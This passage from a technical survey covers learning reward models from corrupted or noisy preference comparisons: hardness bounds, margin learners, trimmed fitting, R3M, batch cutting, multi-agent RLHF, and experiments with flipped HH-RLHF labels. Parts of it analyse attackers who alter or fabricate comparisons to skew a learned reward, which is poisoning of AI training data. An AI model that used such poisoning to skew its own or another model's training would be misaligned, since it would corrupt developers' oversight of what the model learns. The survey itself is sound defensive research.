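| Guarantee | Error if OPT = 5% | Error if OPT = 0.1% | Power of d in the running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3·OPT | 15% | 0.3% | Small and fixed |
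| 10·OPT | 50% | 1% | Small and fixed |
| OPT + 0.1 | 15% | 10.1% | About 100 |
| OPT + 0.01 | 6% | 1.1% | About 10,000 |

At OPT = 5%, a constant factor of C = 10 guarantees only 50% error, which is no better than random guessing, while C = 3 guarantees 15%, the same as polynomial regression at ε = 0.1. When labels are very clean, the constant-factor guarantee is much stronger and takes far less computation to achieve. If near-ties make OPT high, the fast methods guarantee better than random guessing only if C is small enough.

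In a 2015 paper, Daniely brought the factor close to 1 with a polynomial-time approximation scheme for homogeneous halfspaces. The scheme requires difference vectors that point equally often in every direction, as standard Gaussian vectors do. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed factor above 1, but the power of d again grows quickly as the factor approaches 1. At OPT = 5%, a factor of 1.2 would guarantee an error of at most 6%.

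None of the Gaussian lower bounds described above shows that 6% is hard to reach on such data. In the striped datasets, even the best halfspace gets nearly half of the labels wrong. Tiegel pointed out in 2023 that every lower bound then known for Gaussian features had this property, and called it very desirable to find one that doesn't. Huang and Juba's datasets have it too, and they report that no lower bound on the factor C is known. The evidence of hardness for Gaussian features therefore comes from labels that look almost random, not from datasets with 5% mistakes. Without restrictions on the features, the hardness results hold even when a linear reward fits nearly every label.

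### A margin in place of a distribution

Features can also be well behaved by having a margin, which requires most pairs to lie clearly on one side of the plane but assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, scale the difference vectors to length at most 1 and define OPT_γ as the smallest share of pairs that any reward with a weight vector of length at most 1 either misorders or places within γ of its plane. The table gives the main results for arbitrary wrong labels. The last two columns show only the factor that depends on γ, without constants and logarithmic terms.

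| Method | Error, apart from ε | Factor in running time | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | OPT_γ/γ | Polynomial in 1/γ | Small | Small |
| Best improper learners | OPT_γ | 2^(1/γ) | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2019 proper learner | 1.01·OPT_γ | 2^(1/γ²) | 34 million | 10^30 |

All three learners run in time polynomial in the number of features, so going from 768 features to 12,288 adds little running time if the margin stays the same. The improper learners are faster than the proper one, but the number of labels they need is also exponential in 1/γ. The proper learner needs only about 1/(ε²γ²) labels, or 40,000 for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

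The proper learner shrinks the space it has to search. Let M be the average of zzᵀ, which measures how much the difference vectors vary in each direction. If |w\*·z| is at least γ for most of the vectors, then the average of (w\*·z)² is at least γ²/2. The vectors have length at most 1, so the variances along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Only about 1/γ² perpendicular directions can therefore have a variance of order γ², and a substantial part of w\* must lie in the space they span.

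A first version of the algorithm keeps a few more directions, about 1/(εγ²), and tries a fine grid of weights in that space. Ignoring the rest of w\* shifts only a fraction ε of the pairs by more than γ/2. The faster version works in stages. It guesses the part of w\* in the top 1/γ² directions, finds the pairs it misorders, and recomputes M using only those pairs. The difference between w\* and the guess has a large average squared inner product with those pairs, so the algorithm can use the new top directions to correct the guess. Trying every sequence of guesses gives about 2^(1/γ²) candidates, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the algorithm keeps the one with the fewest mistakes.

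For a looser guarantee of α·OPT_γ, the exponent falls to about 1/(αγ)². The algorithm for this case estimates what the average of yz would be if the labels followed w\*, and margins ensure that this average nearly determines the halfspace. Wrong labels can distort the average badly only if many of their errors line up in one direction, so it guesses such directions and corrects the average along each.

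Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a proper learner can't do much better. If a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then for any constant factor α the time must grow at least as 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero. Their proof for α = 1 starts from the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all linked to each other. Each point gets one feature, and the intended reward has a weight of 1/√k on each chosen point and 0 on the others, so the weight vector has length 1. For every two points that aren't linked, the data include a constraint that holds only if at most one of them is chosen. With these weights, each constraint holds with a margin of order 1/√k. Finding the k points thus becomes fitting a reward with 1/γ² proportional to k. For larger α, the proof encodes harder constraint problems in the same way.

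This establishes a gap between proper and improper learning. At γ = 0.1, learning a preference classifier might increase the computation by a factor of about a thousand, while learning a linear reward with the same accuracy increases it by a factor of about 10^30. Logarithmic terms make both figures rough.

Gaussian features don't have a useful margin. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector is usually within about 0.04 of a given plane through the origin. Only about 0.6% of standard Gaussian difference vectors, scaled to length 1, are at least 0.1 from the plane, so OPT_γ at γ = 0.1 is above 99%. To keep 95% of the pairs outside the margin, γ would have to be about 0.002, and 1/γ² would be close to 200,000. A developer can therefore rely on margin results only if the features align with what annotators care about much better than random directions do.

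### When whole pairs are fabricated

A contractor who invents entire comparisons controls the difference vectors as well as the labels. The margin algorithms still apply because they allow any vectors of bounded length. Replacing a share η of the pairs raises OPT_γ on the training data by at most η.

The Gaussian results assume that the features are Gaussian, and the invented pairs break this assumption. In localisation, the contractor could supply pairs that fall inside the band but have huge components parallel to the plane. A slight turn of w greatly changes the score gaps of these pairs, so a few of them can outweigh many genuine pairs.

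The remedy is to look for directions in which the data vary too much. Honest pairs have a variance of 1 in every direction. If 1% of the pairs are fabricated and each of these has a component of length 20 in the same direction, they raise the variance there by about 4, which is easy to detect. The learner can find the direction of greatest variance, remove or downweight the pairs that extend farthest along it, and check again. If the fabricated components have length 3, the variance rises by less than 0.1 and the check may miss them, but they are too short to move the fit far. The learner has to run this check inside each band, because a band contains only a small share of the data and fabricated pairs may be common within it.

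According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, several papers, including Awasthi, Balcan and Long's on localisation, use similar approaches to learn in polynomial time under malicious noise when the uncorrupted data follow a Gaussian or another sufficiently regular distribution. A 2018 paper by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart achieves an error of order OPT under nasty noise, the harsher version of replacement, even for halfspaces with a threshold.

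### Do real embeddings qualify?

Some plausible features are clearly not Gaussian. Suppose one feature records whether an answer contains a table, and 2% of answers do. The difference between two answers is then zero on 96% of the pairs. For a Gaussian variable with mean zero, the average fourth power is three times the square of the variance. For this difference, it is about 25 times. Each coordinate of a language model's hidden state mixes many properties, so it looks smoother, but some weighted combination of coordinates may still behave like the table feature.

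Other departures from Gaussian data are harmless. Suppose answers to some prompts vary five times as much as answers to others, in the same pattern across features. The pooled difference vectors are then no longer Gaussian or even log-concave. But the sign of w·z doesn't depend on the length of z, so one can rescale the features to equal variance, divide each difference vector by its length, and multiply it by the length of a random Gaussian vector. The result is exactly Gaussian, and every reward makes the same mistakes as before. This method fails if the pattern of variation across features differs between prompts.

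Heavy tails within single features are more serious for polynomial regression. Bun and Steinke prove that if the density of a feature falls only as fast as exp(−|x|^0.99), polynomials can't approximate the jump of a halfspace to arbitrary accuracy. A polynomial that stays bounded on average under such a distribution can only be so steep near x = 0, and raising the degree doesn't lift this limit. The approximation does work if the density falls slightly faster, as exp(−|x|). Other methods can still succeed where polynomial regression fails. With one feature, for example, a learner can try every threshold.

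Testable learning formalizes the problem of checking, on the data at hand, the assumption that features are Gaussian. A testable learner either rejects the data or returns a predictor. It must accept Gaussian features with high probability, and whenever it accepts, the predictor's error must be at most OPT + ε even if the features aren't Gaussian. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* addresses the corresponding problem for assumptions about the noise.

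The test can't fully verify that the features are Gaussian. The layered data in Tiegel's proof look Gaussian in all directions but one, and detecting that they aren't Gaussian is as hard as the lattice problem. Checking a few random directions is even less informative, since random projections of high-dimensional data often look Gaussian even when the data are not.

The test only needs to check the properties that the learner uses. For polynomial regression, these are averages of products of features, such as z₁²z₅. Suppose every halfspace f lies between a lower and an upper polynomial whose averages under a Gaussian differ by at most ε. If all the relevant averages in the data match their Gaussian values, the two polynomials also differ by at most ε on average over the data. Each is then within ε of f on average, which is all that the proof for polynomial regression requires. But the test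 must check as many averages as the polynomial has coefficients, so at degree 100 it is as impractical as the regression.

Localisation needs much less, only that each band contain roughly the right share of pairs and have roughly the right low-degree moments. The learner knows where the bands are, so a developer could check both properties in polynomial time. Passing the check would support only the constant-factor guarantee, and failing it would mean that the guarantee doesn't apply but wouldn't show that fitting is hard.

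## Robust reward-learning methods and the assumptions behind their guarantees

The algorithms so far mostly aim for a low disagreement rate. Researchers who design robust RLHF methods usually want the true weights w\* or a good policy instead. A policy is a rule for choosing responses or actions, and its value is the average true reward it earns.

### Low disagreement can still give a bad policy

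Suppose answers have two features. The first is quality, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second is 1 if the answer contains an invented reference, as 1% of answers do, and 0 otherwise. The true weights are (0.5, −0.8), but the fitted weights are (0.5, 0.8). The fitted reward misorders only the pairs in which exactly one answer has an invented reference, which make up just under 2% of random pairs.

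If a developer draws two answers and keeps the one with the higher fitted score, they keep the worse answer 2% of the time. If they draw a hundred answers, at least one has an invented reference 63% of the time, and such an answer then always gets the highest fitted score. A low disagreement rate therefore protects a policy only if the policy's choices are between responses much like those in the data, and each kind of choice comes up about as often as it does there.

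The disagreement rate also doesn't depend on the length of w, since w and 10w order every pair the same way. Length matters when developers penalise a policy for moving away from the original model. In the formula behind DPO, which Bukharin and colleagues restate, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant that depends on the prompt, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7. Replacing w with 10w raises that gap to 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

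Recovering w\* solves both problems. Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1 and the fitted weights are within distance Δ of w\*. Each fitted score is then off by at most Δ, so the response with the highest fitted score has a true score within 2Δ of the best.

The disagreement rate is also close to optimal if honest labels follow Bradley-Terry. The fitted weights can misorder a pair only if its true gap s is at most 2Δ. Each mistake raises the expected disagreement on that pair by σ(s) − σ(−s), which is at most s/2 and so at most Δ. If an attacker alters a fraction ε of the pairs, the rate on the recorded data is therefore within Δ + 2ε of OPT.

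The converse holds only in special cases. With Gaussian features, a reward that misorders 1% of the pairs is within 1.8° of the true direction, though its length can still be wrong. With a rare feature such as the invented references, even the direction can be far off.

### Trimmed fitting after an attack

Mandal and colleagues bound the value of a policy learned from a fixed dataset in which an attacker has rewritten up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, including their features. They assume that rewards are linear and that uncorrupted labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their first algorithm splits the data into three parts and has four steps.

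1. On the first part, estimate how much honest difference vectors vary in each direction, with a method that tolerates corrupted data.
2. On the second part, rescale the difference vectors so that they vary about equally in every direction, and filter out those that lie unusually far away.
3. Fit the weights to what remains by trimmed maximum likelihood.
4. Use the fitted reward and the third part to learn a policy, with an existing reinforcement learning method that tolerates corrupted data.

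The third step uses the trimmed logistic loss. Minimising it exactly is NP-hard, so Mandal and colleagues alternate between two easy operations. They select the (1 − ε)N pairs that the current weights fit best, then refit the weights to those pairs by ordinary logistic regression. They stop when a refit improves the average log-likelihood by less than ε².

If no feature vector is longer than L, this takes at most about L/ε² rounds, which is 10,000 for L = 1 and ε = 1%. The result is only an approximate stationary point, where moving towards the true weights would barely improve the fit to the remaining pairs.

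In the earlier example with the mislabelled long report, this kind of alternation discarded a correct pair instead of the report. Filtering first would remove the report because its difference vector is much longer than the others.

The proof compares how uncorrupted and corrupted pairs affect the fitted weights at a stationary point. Uncorrupted pairs pull the weights towards w\*, more strongly the further the weights are from it. Corrupted pairs that survive filtering can pull the other way, but they make up at most a fraction ε of the data and no longer include extreme outliers, so the two effects can balance only near w\*.

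### What coverage contributes

The uncorrupted pairs can counteract the corrupted ones only if they contain information about every weight. Mandal and colleagues' uniform coverage condition requires the average squared component of the difference vectors to be at least ξL in every direction, for some constant ξ ≥ 5ε.

In the invented-references example, the second feature differs in only 2% of the pairs, so an attacker who can rewrite those pairs controls all the information in the data about that feature's weight. With the features scaled to length at most 1, ξ is about 0.01, and the theorem covers only attackers who alter at most 0.2% of the pairs.

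The condition is harder to meet with more features. If feature vectors have length at most 1, their differences have length at most 2. With d features, the average squared components of these differences along d perpendicular directions therefore add up to at most 4, so the smallest is at most 4/d. For single-turn answers with 768 features, ξ can't exceed 0.0052, and the theorem applies only if at most one pair in a thousand is altered.

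When the condition holds, the distance from the fitted weights to w\* is at most a constant times

(ε/ξ)·exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Without the second term in the exponent, the distance would be proportional to ε. With it, the growth is slightly slower than linear, written ε^(1−o(1)).

For single-turn answers, the bound on policy value is about 2√d times this distance. The following examples assume that one pair in 10,000 is altered, δ is 5%, and both L and the unspecified constant are 1. With ten features and ξ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.7, while possible scores span a range of 6.3. With 768 features and ξ = 0.005, the bound is about 240, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the range of possible scores, 55.

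The covariance estimate in the first step also requires many samples and a lot of computation. The subroutine that Mandal and colleagues cite needs a number of samples polynomial in d^t, and they set t = log(1/ε). At ε = 1% and d = 768, d^t is about 2 × 10^13. Their main theorem requires only about d/ε² comparisons, or 7.7 million here, which would be too few for this subroutine. For a fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in d, but the exponent rises as ε falls.

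### Pessimism when coverage is incomplete

Finding a good policy may not require learning every weight accurately. In the running example, the best policy gives high-quality answers without invented references, and the data contain many such answers. Mandal and colleagues' second condition therefore divides the average squared score gap between a target policy's responses and the data's by the average squared score gap between paired responses in the data. The largest value of this ratio over all weight vectors must be bounded. In the example it is about 2, even though uniform coverage is poor.

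Because the learner can no longer rely on a single fitted w, it keeps every weight vector whose average log-likelihood is within a fixed allowance of the fitted one's. These vectors form a convex set that contains w\* with high probability. For each vector in the set, some policy achieves the largest gain over a reference policy. The learner finds the vector for which this largest gain is smallest, and chooses a policy that is optimal for that vector. This is a form of pessimism, because the learner does not count gains that depend on poorly supported weights.

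For single-turn answers, the allowance is about 6ε√d, or 1.66 with 768 features and ε = 1%. The weights w = 0 always belong to the set because their average logistic loss is only 0.69. The search can therefore return w = 0, under which every policy is equally good.

The running time depends on what the reinforcement learning subroutine returns. If it returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, the learner has to perturb the weights randomly and rerun the subroutine to find which way to change them. This takes about d⁵/ε³ runs for d features, ignoring constants, or 100 million when d = 10 and ε = 10%. The loss in policy value is of order ε^(1/4) when ε is small.

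Mandal and colleagues also build a subroutine that returns the average features of its policy, which give the direction directly. With it, about 1/ε runs are enough, and the loss falls to order √ε. This version needs another coverage condition, that the data's features support the target policy's average features. At ε = 1%, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is 0.32. These values leave out factors that grow with the number of features.

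### R3M: an offset for each comparison

Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, described earlier for DPO, assumes that all labels flip at one known rate. Bukharin and colleagues' R3M lets each comparison have its own error. It adds an offset δᵢ to the score gap of pair i, so the probability of the recorded label becomes σ(gᵢ + δᵢ), where gᵢ = yᵢ(w·zᵢ). A large positive offset makes a label probable even when the reward contradicts it.

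Without a penalty, offsets could explain every label and the reward would learn nothing. R3M therefore adds an L1 penalty, which charges λ times the size of each offset and makes many offsets exactly zero. For fixed weights, the best offset is

δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − gᵢ, 0).

Training alternates between this formula and a gradient step on the reward, so it costs little more than ordinary fitting.

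In one update on the five comparisons from the earlier example, the current weights w are the true ones, (1, 1), the fifth label is wrong, and λ = 0.2, so log(1/λ − 1) is 1.39. Each comparison moves w in the direction yz by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(g) for the ordinary loss and 1 − σ(g + δ) for R3M.

| Pair | Score gap g | Offset δ | Pull, ordinary loss | Pull, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
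| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 5 (wrong label) | −3 | 4.39 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

With a step size of 0.5 and gradients summed over all five pairs, the ordinary loss moves the weights to (0.78, 0.30), which misorders pair 4 and also contradicts the wrong label. R3M moves them to (1.12, 1.02), which keeps the first four pairs in order. At convergence, the ordinary loss ends near (0.41, 0.28) and R3M near (1.47, 1.35). Both then order the first four pairs correctly, but R3M weights accuracy and clarity more equally.

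Pairs 1 and 4 also get offsets, although their labels are correct. When λ is below one half, R3M gives offsets even to some pairs whose labels agree with the reward's ranking.

Adding the offsets is equivalent to changing the loss function. Substituting the best offset back into the objective gives the ordinary logistic loss for gaps above log(1/λ − 1) and a straight line of slope −λ below. This caps the steepness of each pair's loss at λ, but the loss is still convex, so for linear rewards the earlier limits on convex losses apply to R3M. In the example with the long report, the mislabelled pair still outweighs the 99 correct ones because the cap does not limit the length of its difference vector.

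Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite list of responses, each with its own free score. They assume that s of the n comparisons have a nonzero offset, that no offset exceeds a fixed constant C, and that the scores are bounded. The average squared error of the fitted score gaps over the training pairs is then of order

(s + number of scores)/n.

With 1,000 scores and 100,000 comparisons, the error therefore has the same order as with clean data when up to 1,000 labels are biased. But if the squared scores add up to at most 1 and C = 3, the constant in front of the bound exceeds 28,000, so the bound is informative only when fewer than about 7 labels in 100,000 are biased.

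The theorem also sets the penalty so high that R3M reduces to ordinary logistic fitting. This penalty corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula for δᵢ, which makes log(1/λ − 1) minus infinity and every fitted offset zero. The bound therefore holds for ordinary logistic fitting with bounded scores and does not explain why R3M does better in experiments, which use smaller values of λ.

### How R3M performs

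Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on rewards fitted to artificial comparisons. In the harshest test, they flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. The table gives the robots' performance relative to that of robots trained on the true reward, with the ordinary loss first and R3M second.

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
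| 6.25% | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.15, 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.08, 0.16 |

R3M did better in all but one of these nine cases, but neither method performed well with 25% of such flips. Results varied widely between the ten training runs, and some differences were smaller than one standard deviation. R3M's advantage was larger when errors were concentrated on closely matched pairs. With a noisier simulated annotator of that kind, R3M raised Ant's score from 0.67 to 0.85 and Hopper's from 0.41 to 0.65. The comparison favours R3M somewhat, because Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings that gave the robots the highest return averaged over timesteps, and for R3M they also tried nine values of λ, a setting that the ordinary loss does not have.

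They also added the offsets to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on existing human preferences, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The win rate against the starting model rose from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. With 800 test prompts, the standard error of each difference is about 2.4 points if the two results are independent, so neither gain is conclusive by itself. A method that trains once, drops doubtful pairs and trains again reached 62.6% on summaries but used twice the compute.

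R3M gave a positive offset to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Claude 3's judgments matched these labels less often than the others. This suggests that the offsets identify doubtful labels, though Claude 3's preferences may simply differ from the annotators'.

### Cutting away rewards that lose too many votes

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, keep a set of possible rewards and shrink it as comparisons arrive, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. A label is true if it matches the order given by the annotator's reward, and false otherwise. They assume that the number of false labels in each batch is at most a fraction γ of the batch size, rounded up.

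For each batch of N comparisons, the method keeps a reward only if it agrees with at least (1 − γ)N of them, rounded down. The annotator's reward always meets this threshold, so the method never discards it, regardless of which labels are false.

If the five comparisons form one batch and γ = 20%, a reward must match at least four of the five labels to be kept. The true weights (1, 1) meet this threshold, but (1, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 0) do not. The weights (a, b) that meet it have a positive and b between a/2 and 2a, which is about a tenth of all directions. With γ = 0, no weights would be kept, because none match all five labels.

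Finding a surviving reward can be as hard as the original fitting problem, because with a linear reward and a single batch it means finding weights that satisfy a given share of the labels. Xie and colleagues, who use neural rewards, replace each vote and each cut with a smooth sigmoid and run gradient steps on 16 networks with different starting points. They then discard any networks that fail the exact cuts and replace them with slightly altered copies of the rest. The search is not guaranteed to find a surviving reward, even though one exists.

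To save labels, the method queries only pairs on which the networks disagree. In the main experiments, a pair qualified if at least 5 of the 16 networks ranked it differently from the others. If all labels are correct and a measure of how widely good rewards disagree stays bounded, the number of queries needed for an error of ε grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε). Xie and colleagues do not extend this bound to incorrect labels.

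In the tests, a program labelled pairs using the true reward, and a set share of the labels in each batch was then flipped. With 30% flipped, the method scored 417 on a walking task, compared with 277 for an ensemble fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss and 473 for the true reward. With no flips, the method scored 459 and the ensemble 444. The ensemble had only 3 networks, so the two methods differed in more than how they handled errors.

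These tests also met the assumption exactly, because γ equaled the share of labels flipped in every batch. If each label were independently false with probability 20%, a batch of ten would contain more than two false labels 32% of the time. With γ = 20%, the method would then be guaranteed to keep the annotator's reward through 50 batches only if no batch had more than two false labels, which has a probability of about 4 in a billion. A larger γ makes the guarantee more likely to hold, but each cut then removes fewer rewards. When Xie and colleagues raised γ to 30% with exactly 20% of labels flipped, performance on the walking task hardly changed.

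### Several agents with different rewards

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends trimmed fitting to several agents that act in the same environment. Each comparison has one label per agent, and an attacker may alter a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way. The method fits a linear reward for each agent separately.

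The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The Nash gap is the sum of what each agent could gain that way. Nika and colleagues bound the gap by order nε^(1−o(1)) for n agents, given uniform coverage and enough data. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent could depart from it, the bound is of order n√ε.

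They describe both procedures as computationally intractable. The first estimates the Nash gap of every possible joint policy and picks the policy with the smallest estimate. The difficulty comes from finding a Nash equilibrium, not from the corrupted labels, since this problem is believed to be intractable in general games even when the rewards are known.

Nika and colleagues therefore also consider a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random plan and no agent gains by opting out before seeing its part of the plan. Under the weaker coverage condition, they find one in quasi-polynomial time, with a gap that is again of order n√ε.

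### Where the hard cases go

Recovering w\* would also bring the disagreement rate close to OPT, which the hardness theorems rule out for worst-case data. The guarantee for trimmed fitting with uniform coverage is consistent with these theorems because its assumptions exclude such data. In Daniely's hard examples, the average of yz looks almost the same as it would with coin-flip labels. But when honest labels follow Bradley-Terry and the features vary in every direction, this average has a clear component along w\*. An attacker would have to alter a share of the pairs roughly proportional to ξ to hide that component, and the theorem limits ε to a fifth of ξ.

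The table compares the methods. Where it gives an order, it shows only the dependence on the amount of corruption.

| Method | Corruption allowed | Guarantee | Computation | What avoids the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed fitting | Any change to a fraction ε of pairs | Policy value within order ε^(1−o(1)) of the best | Repeated logistic fits, a robust covariance estimate and one robust policy-learning run | Bradley-Terry labels and uniform coverage |
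| Trimmed fitting with pessimism | The same | Policy value within order √ε or ε^(1/4) of a target policy | About 1/ε or d⁵/ε³ policy-learning runs | Bradley-Terry labels and data that cover the target policy |
| R3M | Bounded offsets on s of n labels | Squared gap error of order s/n, plus the error on clean data | One formula per pair and gradient steps | Bradley-Terry labels apart from the offsets, and few offsets |
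| Batch cutting | A fraction γ of the labels in each batch | The true reward is never removed | Gradient search with no guarantee of success | Nothing, so the search can still be hard |
| Several agents, Nash equilibrium | Any change to a fraction ε of comparisons | Gap of order nε^(1−o(1)) or n√ε | Intractable | Bradley-Terry labels and coverage, but the equilibrium is still hard to find |
| Several agents, coarse correlated equilibrium | The same | Gap of order n√ε | Quasi-polynomial time | Bradley-Terry labels, coverage and a weaker equilibrium |

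The guarantees for efficient algorithms do not extend to neural reward models. Nika and colleagues know of no corruption-robust maximum-likelihood method beyond generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that their error bound carries over to neural networks when the true reward is smooth, but the bound applies to the minimiser of the loss, which gradient training may not find.

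## What happens to neural reward models when labels are flipped

Most evidence about how wrong labels affect neural reward models comes from experiments. Researchers usually take an existing preference dataset, flip some of its labels, and measure how much worse the trained reward model gets. But annotators already disagree about the original labels, and it is hard to tell how many of those disagreements are mistakes.

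### How often annotators disagree

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators on about 63% of pairs. Wu also showed some of the pairs to 50 people recruited online, who agreed with the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time.

People also sometimes contradict their own earlier labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

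*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) compared the ratings that the same annotator gave to similar material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, two ratings of nearly identical exchanges were at least 15 points apart in 20% of cases, and one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" three different ratings: 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, annotators never rated the same prompt twice, but their ratings of two differently worded prompts with the same meaning were more than 15 points apart 29% of the time.

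Software can also estimate how many labels are doubtful. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, which flags labels that are unlikely given a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes. Pan and colleagues call these labels only potentially noisy. If the classifier predicts preferences poorly, Cleanlab will flag many correct labels too.

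### Why disagreement is not corruption

Honest annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model often disagree when two responses are close in score. If each picks the better response with probability p, two independent choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.8 this is 68%, the same as the repeat rate after three days. This match rate can result from a score gap of 1.4 with no mistakes, or from firm preferences and pressing the wrong button one time in five.

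An agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine how many labels are wrong. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF that 10–15% of its labels are noise. The same agreement rate would imply about 25% if researchers and annotators erred independently at the same rate, 37% if the researchers were always right, and zero if every disagreement came from a near-tie.

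Calling a label corrupted also assumes that it contradicts the annotator's true preference, and sometimes the annotator may not have one. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to annotators who had no real opinion and 14 to opinions made up on the spot, which depend on what comes to mind. Another four looked like careless reading or confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled preference.

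A fitting algorithm can't distinguish careless labels from those that reflect a minority's taste, but the difference matters to a developer, who might want to discard only the careless ones.

Consistency can also hide corruption. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" is perfectly consistent but may be answering a different question from the one the developer intended. Inconsistent labels can also lean in one direction, which uniform random flips would not. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

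Annotators may not notice when someone changes their labels. In Wu's study, each participant chose the better response in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the next screen presented the rejected response as the chosen one and asked for a justification. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. The screen showed only one response, so they couldn't compare the two. Still, a developer who relied on written justifications to catch recording errors could miss most of them.

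### From the original labels to coin flips

Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the labels of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, chosen at random. At each rate, Wu trained five copies of DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and three of Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), each with a different random seed. Each run used the Bradley-Terry loss and made one pass through the data. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

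Wu measured pairwise accuracy, which is one minus the disagreement rate on the test pairs, and the reward margin, which is the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the other. The reward margin is unrelated to the margin of a halfspace. The table shows how much accuracy DeBERTa lost, starting from about 67%. The last column is a theoretical estimate of how many unswapped pairs would contain as much information as the corrupted set, based on the factor (1 − 2ρ)² for random flips at rate ρ.

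| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Equivalent number of unswapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 103,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 58,000 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26,000 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0 |

The reward margin fell much faster. Wu fitted an S-shaped curve and estimates that DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped, and Gemma's when 32.6% are.

The reward models also relied more on length. The Pearson correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. Wu highlights a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation at 50% swaps, where the Pearson correlation is only 0.15. The rank correlation is still surprising. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about preferences, so the tendency to order responses by length must come from the network itself or from chance patterns in the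 swaps.

### Why accuracy and reward margin come apart

Randomly flipping preference labels at any rate below one half moves each label's probability towards one half but never past it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the flips would therefore shrink every score gap without changing which response scores higher.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 3 is halved when about 15% of the preference labels are swapped. A gap of 2 is halved at 20%, and a very small gap at 25%. DeBERTa's gap halves at 16%, which is within this range. Gemma's halves at 33%, which is too high for the Bradley-Terry model alone to explain.

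Accuracy falls a little because the dataset is finite and flipping labels reduces the information in it. Errors in the test labels can hide part of this fall. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score 75%, and a real loss of two percentage points would appear as a loss of one.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the accuracy score. DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels swapped ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from DeBERTa trained on the original labels, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

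Smaller score gaps are harmless if a developer just picks the highest-scoring response, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but changes in the ranking do matter. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the best, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The gain over a random pick fell from 0.335 with no labels swapped to about zero with half of them swapped. This gain measures agreement with another reward model rather than human judgments of quality.

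Every corrupted reward model gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This doesn't show improvement, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 8. A developer who has a reward model trained on clean labels can detect the damage by comparing its mistakes with those of the corrupted model. In Wu's tests, this detected the damage 64% of the time when 10% of the labels were swapped, and every time when 20% were.

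### Swapping easy or hard pairs

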